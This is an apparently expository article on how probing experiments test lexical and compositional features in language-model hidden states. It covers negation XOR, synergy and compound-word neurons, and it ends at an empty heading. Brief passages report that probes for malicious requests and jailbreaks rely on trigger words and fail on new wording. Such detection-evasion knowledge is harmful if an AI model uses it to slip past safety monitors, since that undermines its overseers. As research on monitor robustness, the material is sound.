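# How probing experiments define and test compositional features in the hidden states of language models

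## What does a linear probe read, and what is a compositional feature?

Probing tests what information a neural network holds partway through its computation. A researcher runs labelled examples through the network, records the numbers it computes internally, and trains a small separate classifier, the probe, to predict the labels from those numbers alone. If the probe does well on examples it wasn't trained on, the numbers contain information about the label in a form that the probe can extract. A linear probe, the simplest common version, multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results.

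Researchers have probed language models for grammatical categories, the language of a text, sentiment, truth and harmful intent. Some of these properties belong to single words, while others depend on how words combine. Texts that differ in meaning nearly always differ in vocabulary too, so a probe for the meaning of a sentence may score well by detecting only a few words that correlate with that meaning.

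### From tokens to hidden states

Most large language models are transformers, the standard architecture according to Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2025). Before a transformer processes a text, software splits it into tokens, each a word or part of a word. A learned lookup table (the "input embedding" in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026)) gives each token a vector, which is a list of often several thousand numbers. This vector, called the token's word vector or non-contextual embedding, does not depend on the surrounding text. "Record" has the same word vector in "a record" and "to record", so a probe given only word vectors must assign both the same part of speech, as Hewitt points out in *Conditional Probing and Usable Information*.

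The network passes these vectors through a stack of layers, and each layer adds two terms to the vector at each position:

$$h_t^{(\ell)} = h_t^{(\ell-1)} + \text{Attn}_t^{(\ell)} + \text{MLP}_t^{(\ell)}$$

The hidden state $h_t^{(\ell)}$ is the network's vector for position $t$ after layer $\ell$. The first layer takes the word vectors as input. The MLP term comes from a small network that processes one position at a time, and only the attention term moves information between positions. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) describes this difference between the two terms.

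At each position, an attention layer multiplies the current vector by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. *From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) explains these terms for non-specialists. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key, divided by a constant, measures how well the two match. In the phrase "not good", suppose the query at "good" scores 2 against the key at "not" and 1 against its own key. The network exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results, so the weights are $e^2/(e^2+e^1) = 0.73$ and $0.27$. Attention then adds an average of the two value vectors at "good", with "not" counting for 73%. From this layer on, the hidden state at "good" differs from the one it would have in "very good", although both started from the same word vector. In models that process text from left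 to right, a position can't receive information from later ones, so "not" receives nothing from "good".

A hidden state is therefore a poor substitute for the word at its position. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* found that linear probes recovered a token's identity from its hidden state least well in the middle layers. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) also tested whether probes could recover neighbouring tokens from a single hidden state, for instance "Star" from the state at "Wars". At the last token of a name, the probes could no longer reliably recover the preceding tokens or the token itself. This effect was absent at other kinds of token.

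### Training and testing a probe

Write $x$ for the vector that goes into the probe. The probe's score is

$$s = w \cdot x + b$$

where $w$ holds one weight per coordinate and $b$ is a fixed offset. A positive score means that the probe assigns the label. In Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, the vectors have between 3,584 and 5,120 coordinates, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. With $x = (2, -1, 0.5)$, $w = (1.5, 0.5, -2)$ and $b = -1$, the score is $3 - 0.5 - 1 - 1 = 0.5$, so the probe says yes. Now move the hidden state by $(1, -3, 0)$. The score stays at 0.5, because the movement is perpendicular to $w$. A linear probe measures position along one direction and is blind to everything else in the vector.

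Training means choosing $w$ and $b$. Most experiments use logistic regression, for which Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, give the quantity to minimise:

$$\sum_i \log\left(1 + e^{-y_i(w\cdot x_i + b)}\right) + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

Each label $y_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$. The example above adds 0.47 to the sum if its true label is $+1$ and 0.97 if it is $-1$. Wrong answers add more than right ones, and confident wrong answers add much more. The last term penalises large weights. Without it, a classifier with thousands of weights and a few hundred examples could fit chance patterns in the training set.

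Researchers test the probe on held-out examples. Some papers report accuracy, and others report the AUC, which is the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). Either figure depends heavily on which negatives the researcher chose. In an example from Gurnee and colleagues, a probe for politicians is trained with politicians' names as positives. If the negatives are other people's names, the probe may detect anything political, including the phrase "the Democratic Party". If the negatives are random tokens, it may detect people in general.

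### One position, the last token or an average

A text of twenty tokens has twenty hidden states at each layer, but the probe takes only one vector as input. The obvious choice for a property of a single word is the hidden state at that word, while there are two common ways to get one vector for a property of a whole text.

One option is to probe the last token. Choo and colleagues do this because attention at that position can reach the entire preceding query. Information about an early word can get there only if the network has carried it there, but the network might copy traces of "excellent" to the end of a review without combining them with the other words. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, found that models do store sentiment away from the emotional words, at names and punctuation marks. When they removed the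 sentiment direction from the hidden states, a model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy at classifying film reviews, and nearly half of that loss came from the commas alone. This leaves open whether the hidden state at a comma represents the sentiment of the whole clause or just information copied from one adjective.

The other solution is to average the hidden states, over the whole text or over a stretch of it (Tsatsos uses the last eight tokens). Averaging has a simple algebraic consequence:

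$$w \cdot \left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t\right) + b = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} (w \cdot h_t) + b$$

A linear probe's score for an average of vectors equals the average of its scores for the individual vectors. When the probe is applied to the average of a sentence's word vectors, each word's score is the same whatever its neighbours are, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" get the same total. If the same probe gives the two sentences different scores at a later layer, the difference must come from what the network did to the vectors in between.

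How much the choice of pooling rule matters depends on the property. Agarwal (2026), in *PoolBench*, compared 19 pooling rules on 17 concepts in three models. The best rule reached an average AUC of 0.780, against 0.764 for the last token, but the gap widened to between 0.042 and 0.113 on concepts of medium difficulty. Probes for causation, contrast and density of negation stayed near chance. Agarwal made the negative examples by deleting or replacing the marker words in the same passages, so a list of those words should separate the classes fairly well. Pooling may lose the few markers among 300 to 500 tokens, so the near-chance results don't show that these concepts are too compositional for a linear probe.

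### Lexical and compositional features

Gurnee and colleagues note that the field has no agreed definition of a feature, and they use the word to mean an interpretable property of the input that most people would recognise. A lexical feature is a property of this kind that a reader can identify from one word, regardless of context. A compositional feature, informally, is one that a reader can identify only by combining information from several words.

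"This word is a plural noun" is close to the lexical end. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) probes for similar properties, namely a word's dictionary form and its inflection. Even these can depend on context, since "sheep" can be singular or plural. "This review is positive" is lexical when the review says "superb", but not when it says "not good", because the reader has to combine two words. "This statement is true" seems even further from the lexical end, since "Paris" and "Rome" each occur in both true and false statements about capitals.

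A feature can belong to a whole text without being compositional. "This text is in French" is a property of many tokens at once, and the probe for it in *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation* (2026) averages hidden states over the whole sequence. But "avec" is evidence of French regardless of the words around it, and a longer text only adds more evidence of the same kind, so the evidence only has to be counted. Gurnee and colleagues also observe that averaging makes it impossible to distinguish a feature for French in general from one for French nouns or French verbs.

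Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, tried to measure the contrast directly. Many concepts become separable at two different depths in a network. Henry predicted that the shallow direction for credibility, for example, would point towards the word vectors of "reliable" and "dubious", and that the deep direction would do so less. The prediction failed because the cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones) was about 0.02 at both depths across 34 pairs of concept and model. As Henry notes, a feature might still depend on which words are present without pointing along any one word's vector, so the result is stronger evidence against this measurement than against the distinction.

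### Other meanings of compositionality

Philosophers and machine-learning researchers also use the word "compositionality" for different things. The principle of compositionality holds that the meanings of an expression's parts and the way they combine determine the meaning of the whole. Russin and colleagues distinguish two readings of it, one about meaning itself and one about how speakers work meanings out. They illustrate the difference with a toy language from the philosopher Gareth Evans, which has ten names and ten predicates, and so a hundred sentences. One speaker might know the twenty words and a rule for combining them, while another might have memorised the meaning of each sentence separately. Both understand every sentence, but only the first understands the language compositionally.

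Evans told the speakers apart by introducing a new word in one sentence and seeing whether they understood it in others. Machine learning researchers have turned this into a behavioural test of compositional generalisation. A system that has learned "dax", "flug" and "flug twice" should be able to carry out "dax twice". In 2018, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published SCAN, a set of about 20,000 simple commands. The training data contained "jump" only on its own, and the test used commands such as "jump twice". Recurrent networks that were nearly perfect on a random split of the data got about 1.2% of these commands right. Russin and colleagues argue that specialised architectures, suitable training and large-scale pretraining have since partly closed the gap.

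A compositional feature in the probing sense differs from both. The speaker who memorised a hundred sentences would fail Evans's test, but the truth of each sentence still depends on the name and the predicate together. A probe of that speaker's internal states could therefore, in principle, find a feature that can't be determined from either word alone. Conversely, a network could pass every behavioural test even if no linear probe found the relevant feature at any layer.

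### When the wording changes

A probe that relies on telltale words can score well as long as the test texts share the vocabulary of the training texts. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to detect malicious requests and got above 98% accuracy on held-out data from the same sources. A classifier that only counted words and short word sequences did nearly as well on that data, mostly scoring above 95%. On two other collections of malicious requests, the probes scored below 45%, in some cases close to zero. Further experiments traced the probes' success to trigger words and the phrasing of instructions.

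Other probes have done better against text-only baselines. Tsatsos tested probes on XSTest, where safe and unsafe prompts share alarming words ("kill a Python process" and "kill a person"), and they beat the best text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 AUC. On prompts from other sources, the margin ranged from 0.03 to 0.20, and the probes wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of the benign requests that sounded harmful. Choo and colleagues probed for what a request requires, such as outside information, and wrote 220 requests with misleading wording. One request states how many cables a report titled "Current Stock" lists and then asks for that number, so answering it doesn't require a stock database. Their probes beat the strongest baseline built on words or sentence embeddings by about 20 to 24 percentage points. Hidden states can therefore hold information that word counts don't, though the probes'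 advantage varies with the test set.

### What "needs several words" is a claim about

If a researcher reports that a probe for positive reviews has found a feature that depends on several words together, the claim might be about the label. It would then mean that no tally of single words correctly labels every review that people could write.

A probing result might also reflect the dataset rather than the concept in general. An experiment in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) removed from its test sets every text that contained any of the 50 words most predictive of a concept. For jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get round a model's safety training, this left no positive examples, because every jailbreak in the test set contained at least one of those words, however subtle the concept itself may be.

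A claim about the hidden state concerns what the vector encodes. It might encode the sentiment of "not good" as a whole, or it might encode "not" and "good" separately and leave a later classifier to combine them. A claim about the network's computation is that the network itself combined the words and that its later layers depend on the result. Tigges and colleagues looked for evidence of this dependence by removing a direction, and performance fell. Hewitt argues that probing doesn't need such evidence, since other systems may build on a representation whose contents the original network never uses. Researchers who disagree about Hewitt's argument can therefore disagree about whether the same probe, with the same accuracy, has found a compositional feature.

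## When does a label need more than one word?

A researcher can determine whether a label depends on one word or several from the texts and their labels alone, before running a network on the texts. This matters for probing because a linear probe only adds up evidence, and adding is enough to predict some labels that depend on several words.

### Four kinds of label

Let $x_w$ be 1 if the word $w$ occurs in a text and 0 if it doesn't, and let $y$ be the label, 1 for yes and 0 for no. The simplest labels are a function of one word:

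$$y = f(x_w)$$

"Does this text contain the word 'Paris'?" is an example. A classifier can look for that word and ignore the rest.

For an additive label, each word has a score $a_w$, and the label is yes when the scores of the words present add up to more than a threshold $\theta$:

$$y = 1 \quad \text{if} \quad \sum_w a_w x_w > \theta$$

The label "this text contains both 'social' and 'security'" roughly stands in for mentions of the benefits programme. Neither word is enough by itself, since texts about social media or airport security contain one of them. But if each word scores 1 and the threshold is 1.5, a text with both words totals 2 and a text with only one totals 1, so the rule labels every text correctly. A label can therefore need two words and still be additive. This matters for compound words like "social security", and Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that respond to compounds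 of this type.

Other labels depend on which words occur, but no choice of scores and threshold reproduces them. These labels involve an interaction:

$$y = g(x_1, x_2, \ldots) \quad \text{with } g \text{ not additive}$$

Adding up word scores can't give the right sentiment for all four of "good", "bad", "not good" and "not bad", because "not" makes "good" negative and "bad" positive. If $G$, $B$ and $N$ are the scores of "good", "bad" and "not", and a phrase is labelled positive when its total exceeds a threshold $\theta$, then the positive phrases "good" and "not bad" need $G > \theta$ and $N + B > \theta$, so $G + B + N > 2\theta$. The negative phrases "bad" and "not good" need $B \le \theta$ and $N + G \le \theta$, so $G + B + N \le 2\theta$, which contradicts the first result. A sum can get at most three of the four phrases right. For instance, $G = N = 1$, $B = 0$ and $\theta = 0.5$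 fail only on "not good". This pattern is called exclusive or (XOR), because a phrase is negative when it contains exactly one of "not" and "bad".

Finally, a label may depend on the order of the words or on the structure of the sentence. Write $w_t$ for the word at position $t$:

$$y = g(w_1, w_2, \ldots, w_n)$$

A classifier whose only input is which words occur can't distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog", however complicated its rule. Adding up word vectors loses the order too. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) discusses fixing this by multiplying each vector by a matrix that depends on the word's role before adding. Doubling the first noun's vector is a simple case. With "dog" as $(1, 0)$ and "man" as $(0, 1)$, the nouns in "dog bites man" sum to $(2, 1)$ and those in "man bites dog" sum to $(1, 2)$. A linear probe with weights $(1, -1)$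 then scores the first sentence $+1$ and the second $-1$.

A label can depend on word order without any interaction between words, provided that a word's score can vary with its position. Scores based on fixed positions stop working when sentence structure varies. In "the man the dog bit went home", the dog is the biter but comes after the man, so the classifier needs information about the sentence's structure.

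### How much information each word gives

Accuracy is a crude measure of what a word contributes. Information theory offers a finer one, based on entropy, the uncertainty about a label:

$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y) \log_2 p(y)$$

The unit is the bit. A label that is positive half the time has an entropy of 1 bit, like a fair coin. A label that is positive 90% of the time has 0.469 bits, because a guesser is already fairly sure of it. The information that a word $X$ gives about the label is the amount by which knowing $X$ reduces this uncertainty on average:

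$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$$

The table lists the four phrases again, with two sets of frequencies.

| Phrase | Sentiment | Share if half contain "not" | Share if 10% contain "not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | positive | 25% | 45% |
| bad | negative | 25% | 45% |
| not good | negative | 25% | 5% |
| not bad | positive | 25% | 5% |

Suppose the phrases "good", "bad", "not good" and "not bad" are equally common. Half of the phrases with "good" are positive, and so are half of those with "bad", so the adjective alone gives 0 bits of information about the label. The presence or absence of "not" alone also gives 0 bits. Together, they determine the label and give the full 1 bit. A rule that adds a separate score for each word can label at most 75% of the phrases correctly.

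If only 10% of the phrases contain "not", the adjective alone predicts the label with 90% accuracy. It provides 0.531 bits of information about the label, while "not" alone still provides none. The remaining 0.469 bits come only from combining the two words. The scores that failed on "not good" still fail on it, but it now makes up only 5% of the data, so an additive rule reaches 95% accuracy. In general, if a share $p$ of the phrases (up to a half) contain "not", the adjective alone has an accuracy of $1 - p$ and the best additive rule has an accuracy of $1 - p/2$.

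"Not good" means the same thing in both columns, but individual words almost entirely determine sentiment in one dataset, while in the other it depends entirely on how the words combine. A researcher who reports 95% accuracy for a sentiment probe has shown very little about negation if the test data look like the last column.

A classifier can label even the balanced dataset correctly without learning a general rule for negation. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) gives an almost identical example, with "very good" and "very bad" in place of the bare adjectives. A classifier that memorises the four word pairs labels them all correctly, but it also labels "not very good" as positive because the phrase contains "very good". An interaction in the data shows that single words aren't enough to predict the label, but it doesn't show whether a classifier has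 learned a rule or memorised a list of pairs.

Labels that depend on word order vary with the data in the same way. Mahowald, Diachek and colleagues (2022), in *Experimentally measuring the redundancy of grammatical cues in transitive clauses*, took verbs with their subjects and objects from naturally occurring sentences, removed grammatical endings and shuffled the nouns. They asked people which noun did the action. English speakers were right about 89% of the time, and Russian speakers about 87%. A neural network trained on a similar task reached a median of 87% across 30 languages. With an error rate of 11% on a two-way choice, word order can add at most 0.5 bits to the information in the unordered words.

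People can tell who chewed whom from the words "dog", "bone" and "chew" without knowing their order, but they need the order for "Ray helped Lu". Mahowald and colleagues also discuss "map", "traveler" and "baffled". The verb makes the map the likelier subject, even though travelers usually do things and maps usually don't. A classifier that gave each noun a fixed score for being a subject would get this wrong. So in many real sentences, which noun is the subject depends on an interaction among the words and not on their order, although speakers could always reverse the roles.

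### When the modifier becomes the telling word

In the last column of the table, positive and negative phrases contain "not" equally often. Suppose instead that polite reviewers phrase 90% of their complaints as "not good" and 10% of their praise as "not bad". "Good" occurs in 90% of both the positive and the negative phrases, so the adjective gives 0 bits of information about the label. "Not" predicts a complaint with 90% accuracy and gives 0.531 bits.

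Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, analyzes a toy grammar in which the negator and the adjective are both uninformative about the label only when exactly half of the positive sentences and half of the negative ones contain a negation. Larger grammars add more conditions like this, so Eisenstein expects perfectly uninformative words to be extremely rare.

In natural language inference, a classifier decides whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports that every example with the words "nobody is" had the label "contradiction", probably because annotators found it easy to contradict a sentence about a boy in a pool by writing that nobody is in a pool. So although a negator seems to need other words to act on, it can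 predict the label by itself.

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue that in a proper test of language understanding no single word should carry any information about the label, so with two labels $p(y \mid x_i) = 0.5$ for every word $i$. "Amazing" predicts praise in film reviews, but a competent reader knows that it can occur in a negated or sarcastic sentence. Their paper, *Competency Problems*, also models how imbalances arise. If dataset builders discard an example with probability $r$ whenever a word appears with an unexpected label, the share of the word's remaining examples that have the expected label rises from 0.5 to $1/(2-r)$, or 0.556 when $r = 0.2$.

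When Gardner and colleagues tested every word in SNLI, a widely used inference dataset, they found a very large number of violations, even for words like "for" and "to". Common words fail easily because the test becomes stricter the more often a word occurs. At a cut-off of five standard errors, a word that occurs 100 times in a two-label dataset fails if 75% of its examples share a label, and a word that occurs 10,000 times fails at 52.5%. Hardly any natural dataset is free of lexical cues by this standard, so it is more useful to know how large a cue is than whether it exists.

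Eisenstein objects that the strict view treats different kinds of cues the same way. In "the pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" may predict praise if the reviewers like pizza. Replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses the sentiment, but replacing "pizza" with "movie" usually doesn't change it. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) draws a similar distinction between punctuation, which is neither necessary nor sufficient for the sentiment of a review, and negation words such as "not", which are necessary (even an ideal reader has to take account of them) but not sufficient.

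The disagreement is about whether to count how often words and labels occur together or to consider how the label would change if a word changed. The two approaches lead to opposite conclusions about "not" in the balanced table. The word carries no information about the label by itself, but adding or removing it always reverses the label. A probe's accuracy depends on the frequencies, since the probe will learn to use "pizza" as readily as "amazing". We learn more about the concept itself by considering word changes.

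### Counting the changes that flip a label

Hahn, Jurafsky and Futrell (2021), in *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks*, turn word changes into a number. In its basic form, the sensitivity of a label at a given input is how many positions one could change, one at a time, so as to flip the label:

$$s(f,x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\left[f(x) \neq f(x^{\oplus i})\right]$$

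Here $x^{\oplus i}$ is the input with its $i$-th yes-or-no entry reversed. For the four sentiment phrases, the entries are whether "not" is present and which adjective follows, and the sensitivity is always 2. For the "social security" label, the sensitivity is 2 when both words are present, 1 when one is present and 0 when neither is, which averages to 1 if all four cases are equally common. The extreme case is parity, meaning whether the number of reversed entries is odd or even. Changing any single entry flips the label, and no linear function of the individual entries predicts it better than chance.

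Real texts need a more elaborate version, because most random word changes produce nonsense. Hahn and colleagues had one language model suggest plausible replacements for words and phrases and a second model label the results. Their measure, block sensitivity, takes separate stretches of the text and adds up how much the label varies when each is replaced. "A gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" has a block sensitivity of 0.93. Its adjectives are all positive, so replacing one rarely changes the label. "A painfully funny ode to bad behavior" scores 1.88, and replacing any of three separate stretches can make it negative.

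Across 15 tasks, block sensitivity was low for ordinary text classification and highest for tasks designed to require reasoning. On tasks with higher block sensitivity, a classifier based on averaged word vectors tended to beat always guessing the most common label by a smaller margin (a correlation of $-0.71$). The sensitivity estimates depend on the models that produce them, but Hahn and colleagues also had people label the altered texts. On the two tasks they checked, sensitivities calculated from the human labels correlated with the automatic estimates at 0.85 and 0.91.

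High sensitivity makes an interaction likely but doesn't prove there is one. Suppose a label is decided by majority vote among three words, and the vote is two to one. Changing either word in the majority flips the label, so the sensitivity is 2, the same as for "not good". Yet adding up the votes and applying a threshold always gives the correct label.

### Synergy and the dispute over redundancy

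The bit that "not" and the adjective give together, and neither gives alone, has a name in information theory: synergy. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, introduced a method now known as partial information decomposition, which divides what two sources reveal about a target into parts. Redundant information $R$ is available from either source, unique information $U_1$ or $U_2$ from only one of them, and synergy $S$ from the two together:

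$$I(X_1;Y) = R + U_1$$
$$I(X_2;Y) = R + U_2$$
$$I(X_1,X_2;Y) = R + U_1 + U_2 + S$$

A researcher can calculate the left-hand sides from the data, but Riedl and Rosas (2026) point out in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that this leaves three equations with four unknowns. The decomposition therefore needs a definition of one of the unknowns, and most proposals define redundancy.

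For "not good", the choice makes no difference as long as no part is negative. "Not" gives 0 bits on its own in both columns of the table, so $R$ and the unique part of "not" must both be zero. The synergy is then 1 bit in the balanced data and 0.469 bits when 10% of the phrases contain "not".

"Social security" is less clear-cut. If all four combinations are equally common, the label has 0.811 bits of entropy and each word alone gives 0.311. Williams and Beer define redundancy by taking, for each value of the label, the smaller of the amounts of information that the sources give about it, and averaging:

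$$I_{\min} = \sum_y p(y) \min_i I(Y{=}y; X_i)$$

The two words play identical roles here, so the redundancy is 0.311 bits, neither word has unique information, and the synergy is $0.811 - 0.311 = 0.5$ bits. If we instead assume that words occurring independently of each other can't share information, the redundancy is zero, each word has 0.311 unique bits, and the synergy is 0.189 bits. The synergy is positive under either definition, even though a sum of the two words' scores predicts the label perfectly. Positive synergy therefore shows that the two words provide some information jointly, but not that adding their scores would fail.

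*A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) was among the early criticisms of Williams and Beer's definition. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) explains at length the standard counterexample, a target that copies two independent sources. With words as the sources, the target could be a label that records which of the four equally common phrases occurred. "Not" gives one of the label's two bits and the adjective gives the other. Williams and Beer's formula gives 1 bit of redundancy, and so 1 bit of synergy. The critics' intuition is that each word has one unique bit and that the synergy is zero.

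Critics proposed an axiom to enforce that intuition. It requires the redundancy to equal the information the sources have about each other when the target is a copy of the sources. *Reconsidering unique information* (2014) then proved that, once there are three sources, this axiom can't hold together with Williams and Beer's own axioms and the requirement that no part be negative. Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches and find no consensus. Researchers disagree partly about whether renaming the four phrases A, B, C and D may change the answer. Most assume it must not, but after the renaming the label no longer looks like a pair of copied words, which weakens the intuition behind the axiom. The choice of measure also affects results. *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) applied several measures to one small distribution. Some counted everything a single source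 revealed as redundant, others counted it as unique, and one gave a negative redundancy.

A vocabulary of many thousands of words makes the decomposition difficult under any definition. A full decomposition has 4 parts for two sources, 18 for three and 7,828,352 for six. Riedl and Rosas call it intractable for six or more sources, and list workarounds such as calculating only selected parts or averaging over small groups. But the roughly 28,000 distinct words in SNLI form about 392 million pairs, and the words in most pairs will seldom or never appear in the same sentence. Looking only at pairs also misses three-word parity, where any two of the words give no information without the third.

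A finite sample can also inflate estimates of synergy. If every text in a dataset is different, the full text identifies the label perfectly, even if a researcher assigned the labels by coin toss. A naive estimate would then attribute to word combinations everything that single words don't explain. Synergy is easiest to interpret for small, designed sets of phrases, where a researcher knows the frequency of every combination. For ordinary text, comparing additive and more flexible classifiers on held-out examples is more practical, though the result depends on the choice of classifiers.

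### Labels that only need a tally

A classifier for French only has to count evidence, and topic labels usually work the same way. If the writer's choice of each word depended only on the language, the evidence for French would be exactly a sum:

$$\log_2 \frac{P(\text{French} \mid \text{text})}{P(\text{English} \mid \text{text})} = \log_2 \frac{P(\text{French})}{P(\text{English})} + \sum_t \log_2 \frac{P(w_t \mid \text{French})}{P(w_t \mid \text{English})}$$

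Suppose French and English are equally likely beforehand, and a text has three words that are each four times as common in French. Each word adds 2 to the base-2 log odds of French, for a total of 6, or odds of 64 to 1. If the text also contains "weekend", which is eight times as common in English, the total falls to 3 and the odds to 8 to 1. "Weekend" lowers the total but doesn't change how much a word like "avec" adds to it. "Not", however, reverses the contribution of the adjective it modifies.

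Real words aren't independent in this way. "Parce" is nearly always followed by "que", so "que" adds almost no new evidence once "parce" has appeared, and the sum counts the same evidence twice. This can make a classifier overconfident, but the repeated evidence still points towards French. Training can correct for some of the overlap by giving both words smaller weights.

Labels of this type can still have positive synergy. Suppose two clues to the language are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent. One clue gives 0.278 bits of information about the language, and the two together give 0.461 bits, less than twice as much because their evidence overlaps. Under Williams and Beer's definition, 0.278 bits of that total are redundant and 0.183 bits are synergy, although neither clue modifies the other. The second clue is useful because it confirms or contradicts the first.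 A researcher who took any positive synergy as a sign of composition would have to count language identification as compositional.

Sentiment falls somewhere between language and the "not good" table, depending on the texts. Hahn and colleagues found that the sensitivity of text classification labels, including sentiment, rises steeply with length over very short sentences and then levels off, whereas the sensitivity of grammaticality judgments keeps rising. In a long review, many words typically express the same verdict, so misreading one negation seldom changes the overall sentiment. On such reviews, a sentiment probe can succeed much as a probe for French does, by adding up evidence from individual words.

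## Do fixed phrases and words split into several tokens count?

Whether a label needs more than one word depends on what counts as a word, because language models process tokens, which can be parts of words. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* gives the example of "northeastern", which the tokenizer of Meta's Llama-2-7b splits into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". None of these tokens identifies the word or means anything like "north" or "east". A probe that recognises "northeastern" has found a compositional feature if "compositional" means "needs several tokens", but a lexical feature if it means "needs several words".

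If we count tokens, whether a feature is compositional depends on arbitrary details of spelling and the tokenizer. Llama-2-7b splits "Hawaii" into two tokens and "hawaii" into four. Llama-3-8b has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, four times as many as Llama-2-7b, so a word may be several tokens in one model and a single token in the other. Counting words avoids this problem, but the answer then depends on where a language puts spaces. "Blood pressure" is two words in English and one in German ("Blutdruck"), and it would be odd if only the English feature were compositional.

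One could also count units of meaning, so that a name, a compound or an idiom counts once. This requires a list of such units, drawn from a dictionary or from evidence about which groups of tokens a network treats as a single unit.

### Compound words in single neurons

Gurnee and colleagues studied phrases by probing neurons, by which they mean the numbers inside an MLP layer just after its nonlinear step. They used sparse probes, which are linear probes with at most $k$ nonzero weights. With $k = 1$, the probe reads a single neuron. They probed for over 100 features in seven Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

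Their features included 21 compounds such as "social security", "prime factors" and "blood pressure", whose words mean something quite different on their own. For each compound they collected 2,000 short texts that end with the phrase, 4,000 that end with its first word followed by a different word, and 4,000 that end with its second word preceded by a different word. The probe read the neurons at the last token. For "social security", a neuron that responded to "security" regardless of the word before it would fire on 6,000 texts, only a third of which end with the full phrase.

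Adding a score for each word and applying a threshold is enough to label these texts, so an ordinary linear probe on the hidden state at "security" might do the combining itself. It would only need a trace of "social" that attention had copied there. A probe restricted to one neuron receives one number and has nothing to add up. If it succeeds, the network's own weights have brought the two words together. Gurnee and colleagues describe how a neuron could do this:

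$$\text{output} = \max(0,\; x + y - 1)$$

Here $x$ is 1 if the previous token is "social", and $y$ is 1 if the current token is "security". The output is 1 when $x$ and $y$ are both 1, and 0 otherwise.

For every compound, many individual neurons distinguished the phrase from its separate words almost perfectly. But when tested on a much wider range of text, the same neurons fired for a huge variety of unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". Of the 20 inputs that activated it most in a search of 10 billion tokens, 16 were German words beginning with "Schönhe".

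### Why one neuron serves many phrases

There are far more phrases than neurons. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about a billion two-token sequences, and the largest of the seven models has 524,288 neurons. Gurnee and colleagues argue that networks get around this limit through superposition, representing more features than there are dimensions by using the same neurons for several features.

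Suppose three neurons all fire for "social security", and each also fires for one other phrase: "prime factors", "credit card" and "blood pressure", respectively. Counting each firing as 1, the three neurons sum to 3 for "social security" and 1 for each of the other phrases, so the sum identifies "social security" even though no single neuron does. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer that worked roughly like this. Each responded more strongly to some other inputs than to "social security", yet their sum separated the phrase nearly perfectly from everything else in the data.

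Sharing works well for phrases because they exclude each other. A token can't be the end of both "social security" and "prime factors", so the network never has to represent both at the same position. It also helps that the two words of a phrase are either there or not.

Features such as "this is Python code" and "this text is in French", by contrast, hold for long stretches of text alongside many other features, and the evidence for them comes in many small pieces. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that each seemed dedicated to a single such feature, mostly in the middle layers. One neuron fired on the keyword "return" in the programming language Go but not in other languages. When they set a French neuron to zero in the smallest model, the model's prediction error on French text rose by 8% on average, while other text was nearly unaffected. In the largest model, removing one such neuron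 raised the error by only 0.2%.

The Go neuron must use other tokens, because "return" looks the same in every programming language. It probably draws on more tokens than a "social security" neuron does. But it may only be adding up evidence from separate tokens, so the number of tokens a feature depends on is a poor guide to how compositional it is.

### What the choice of examples hides

The compound neurons show why Gurnee and colleagues warn about negative examples. The negatives contained one word of the phrase, so the probes showed that a neuron needed both words, but not that it ignored other phrases, because the data contained almost none. Rare negatives cause a similar problem. A neuron for the titles of scientific papers scored above 0.95 out of 1 on a standard measure of accuracy, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were section headings, which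 are so rare among random tokens that they barely affected the score.

They also warn about averaging over a span. If they had averaged activations over both words of "social security", a neuron that always fires on "social" and another that always fires on "security" would together have identified the phrase, although neither detects it alone. Probing only the last token avoids this. For the language features, they averaged over whole texts, then checked the activations token by token to rule out neurons that fire only on, say, French nouns.

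When a probe needs several neurons, it is also unclear whether those neurons share one feature, as with "social security", or each represent a separate feature. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a living female soccer player, whom a network could represent with one neuron for being alive, one for being female and one for soccer. A probe with $k = 3$ would do well whether the neurons shared one feature or represented three, but only with three separate features would the probe itself be combining them into the concept.

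### How models assemble split words

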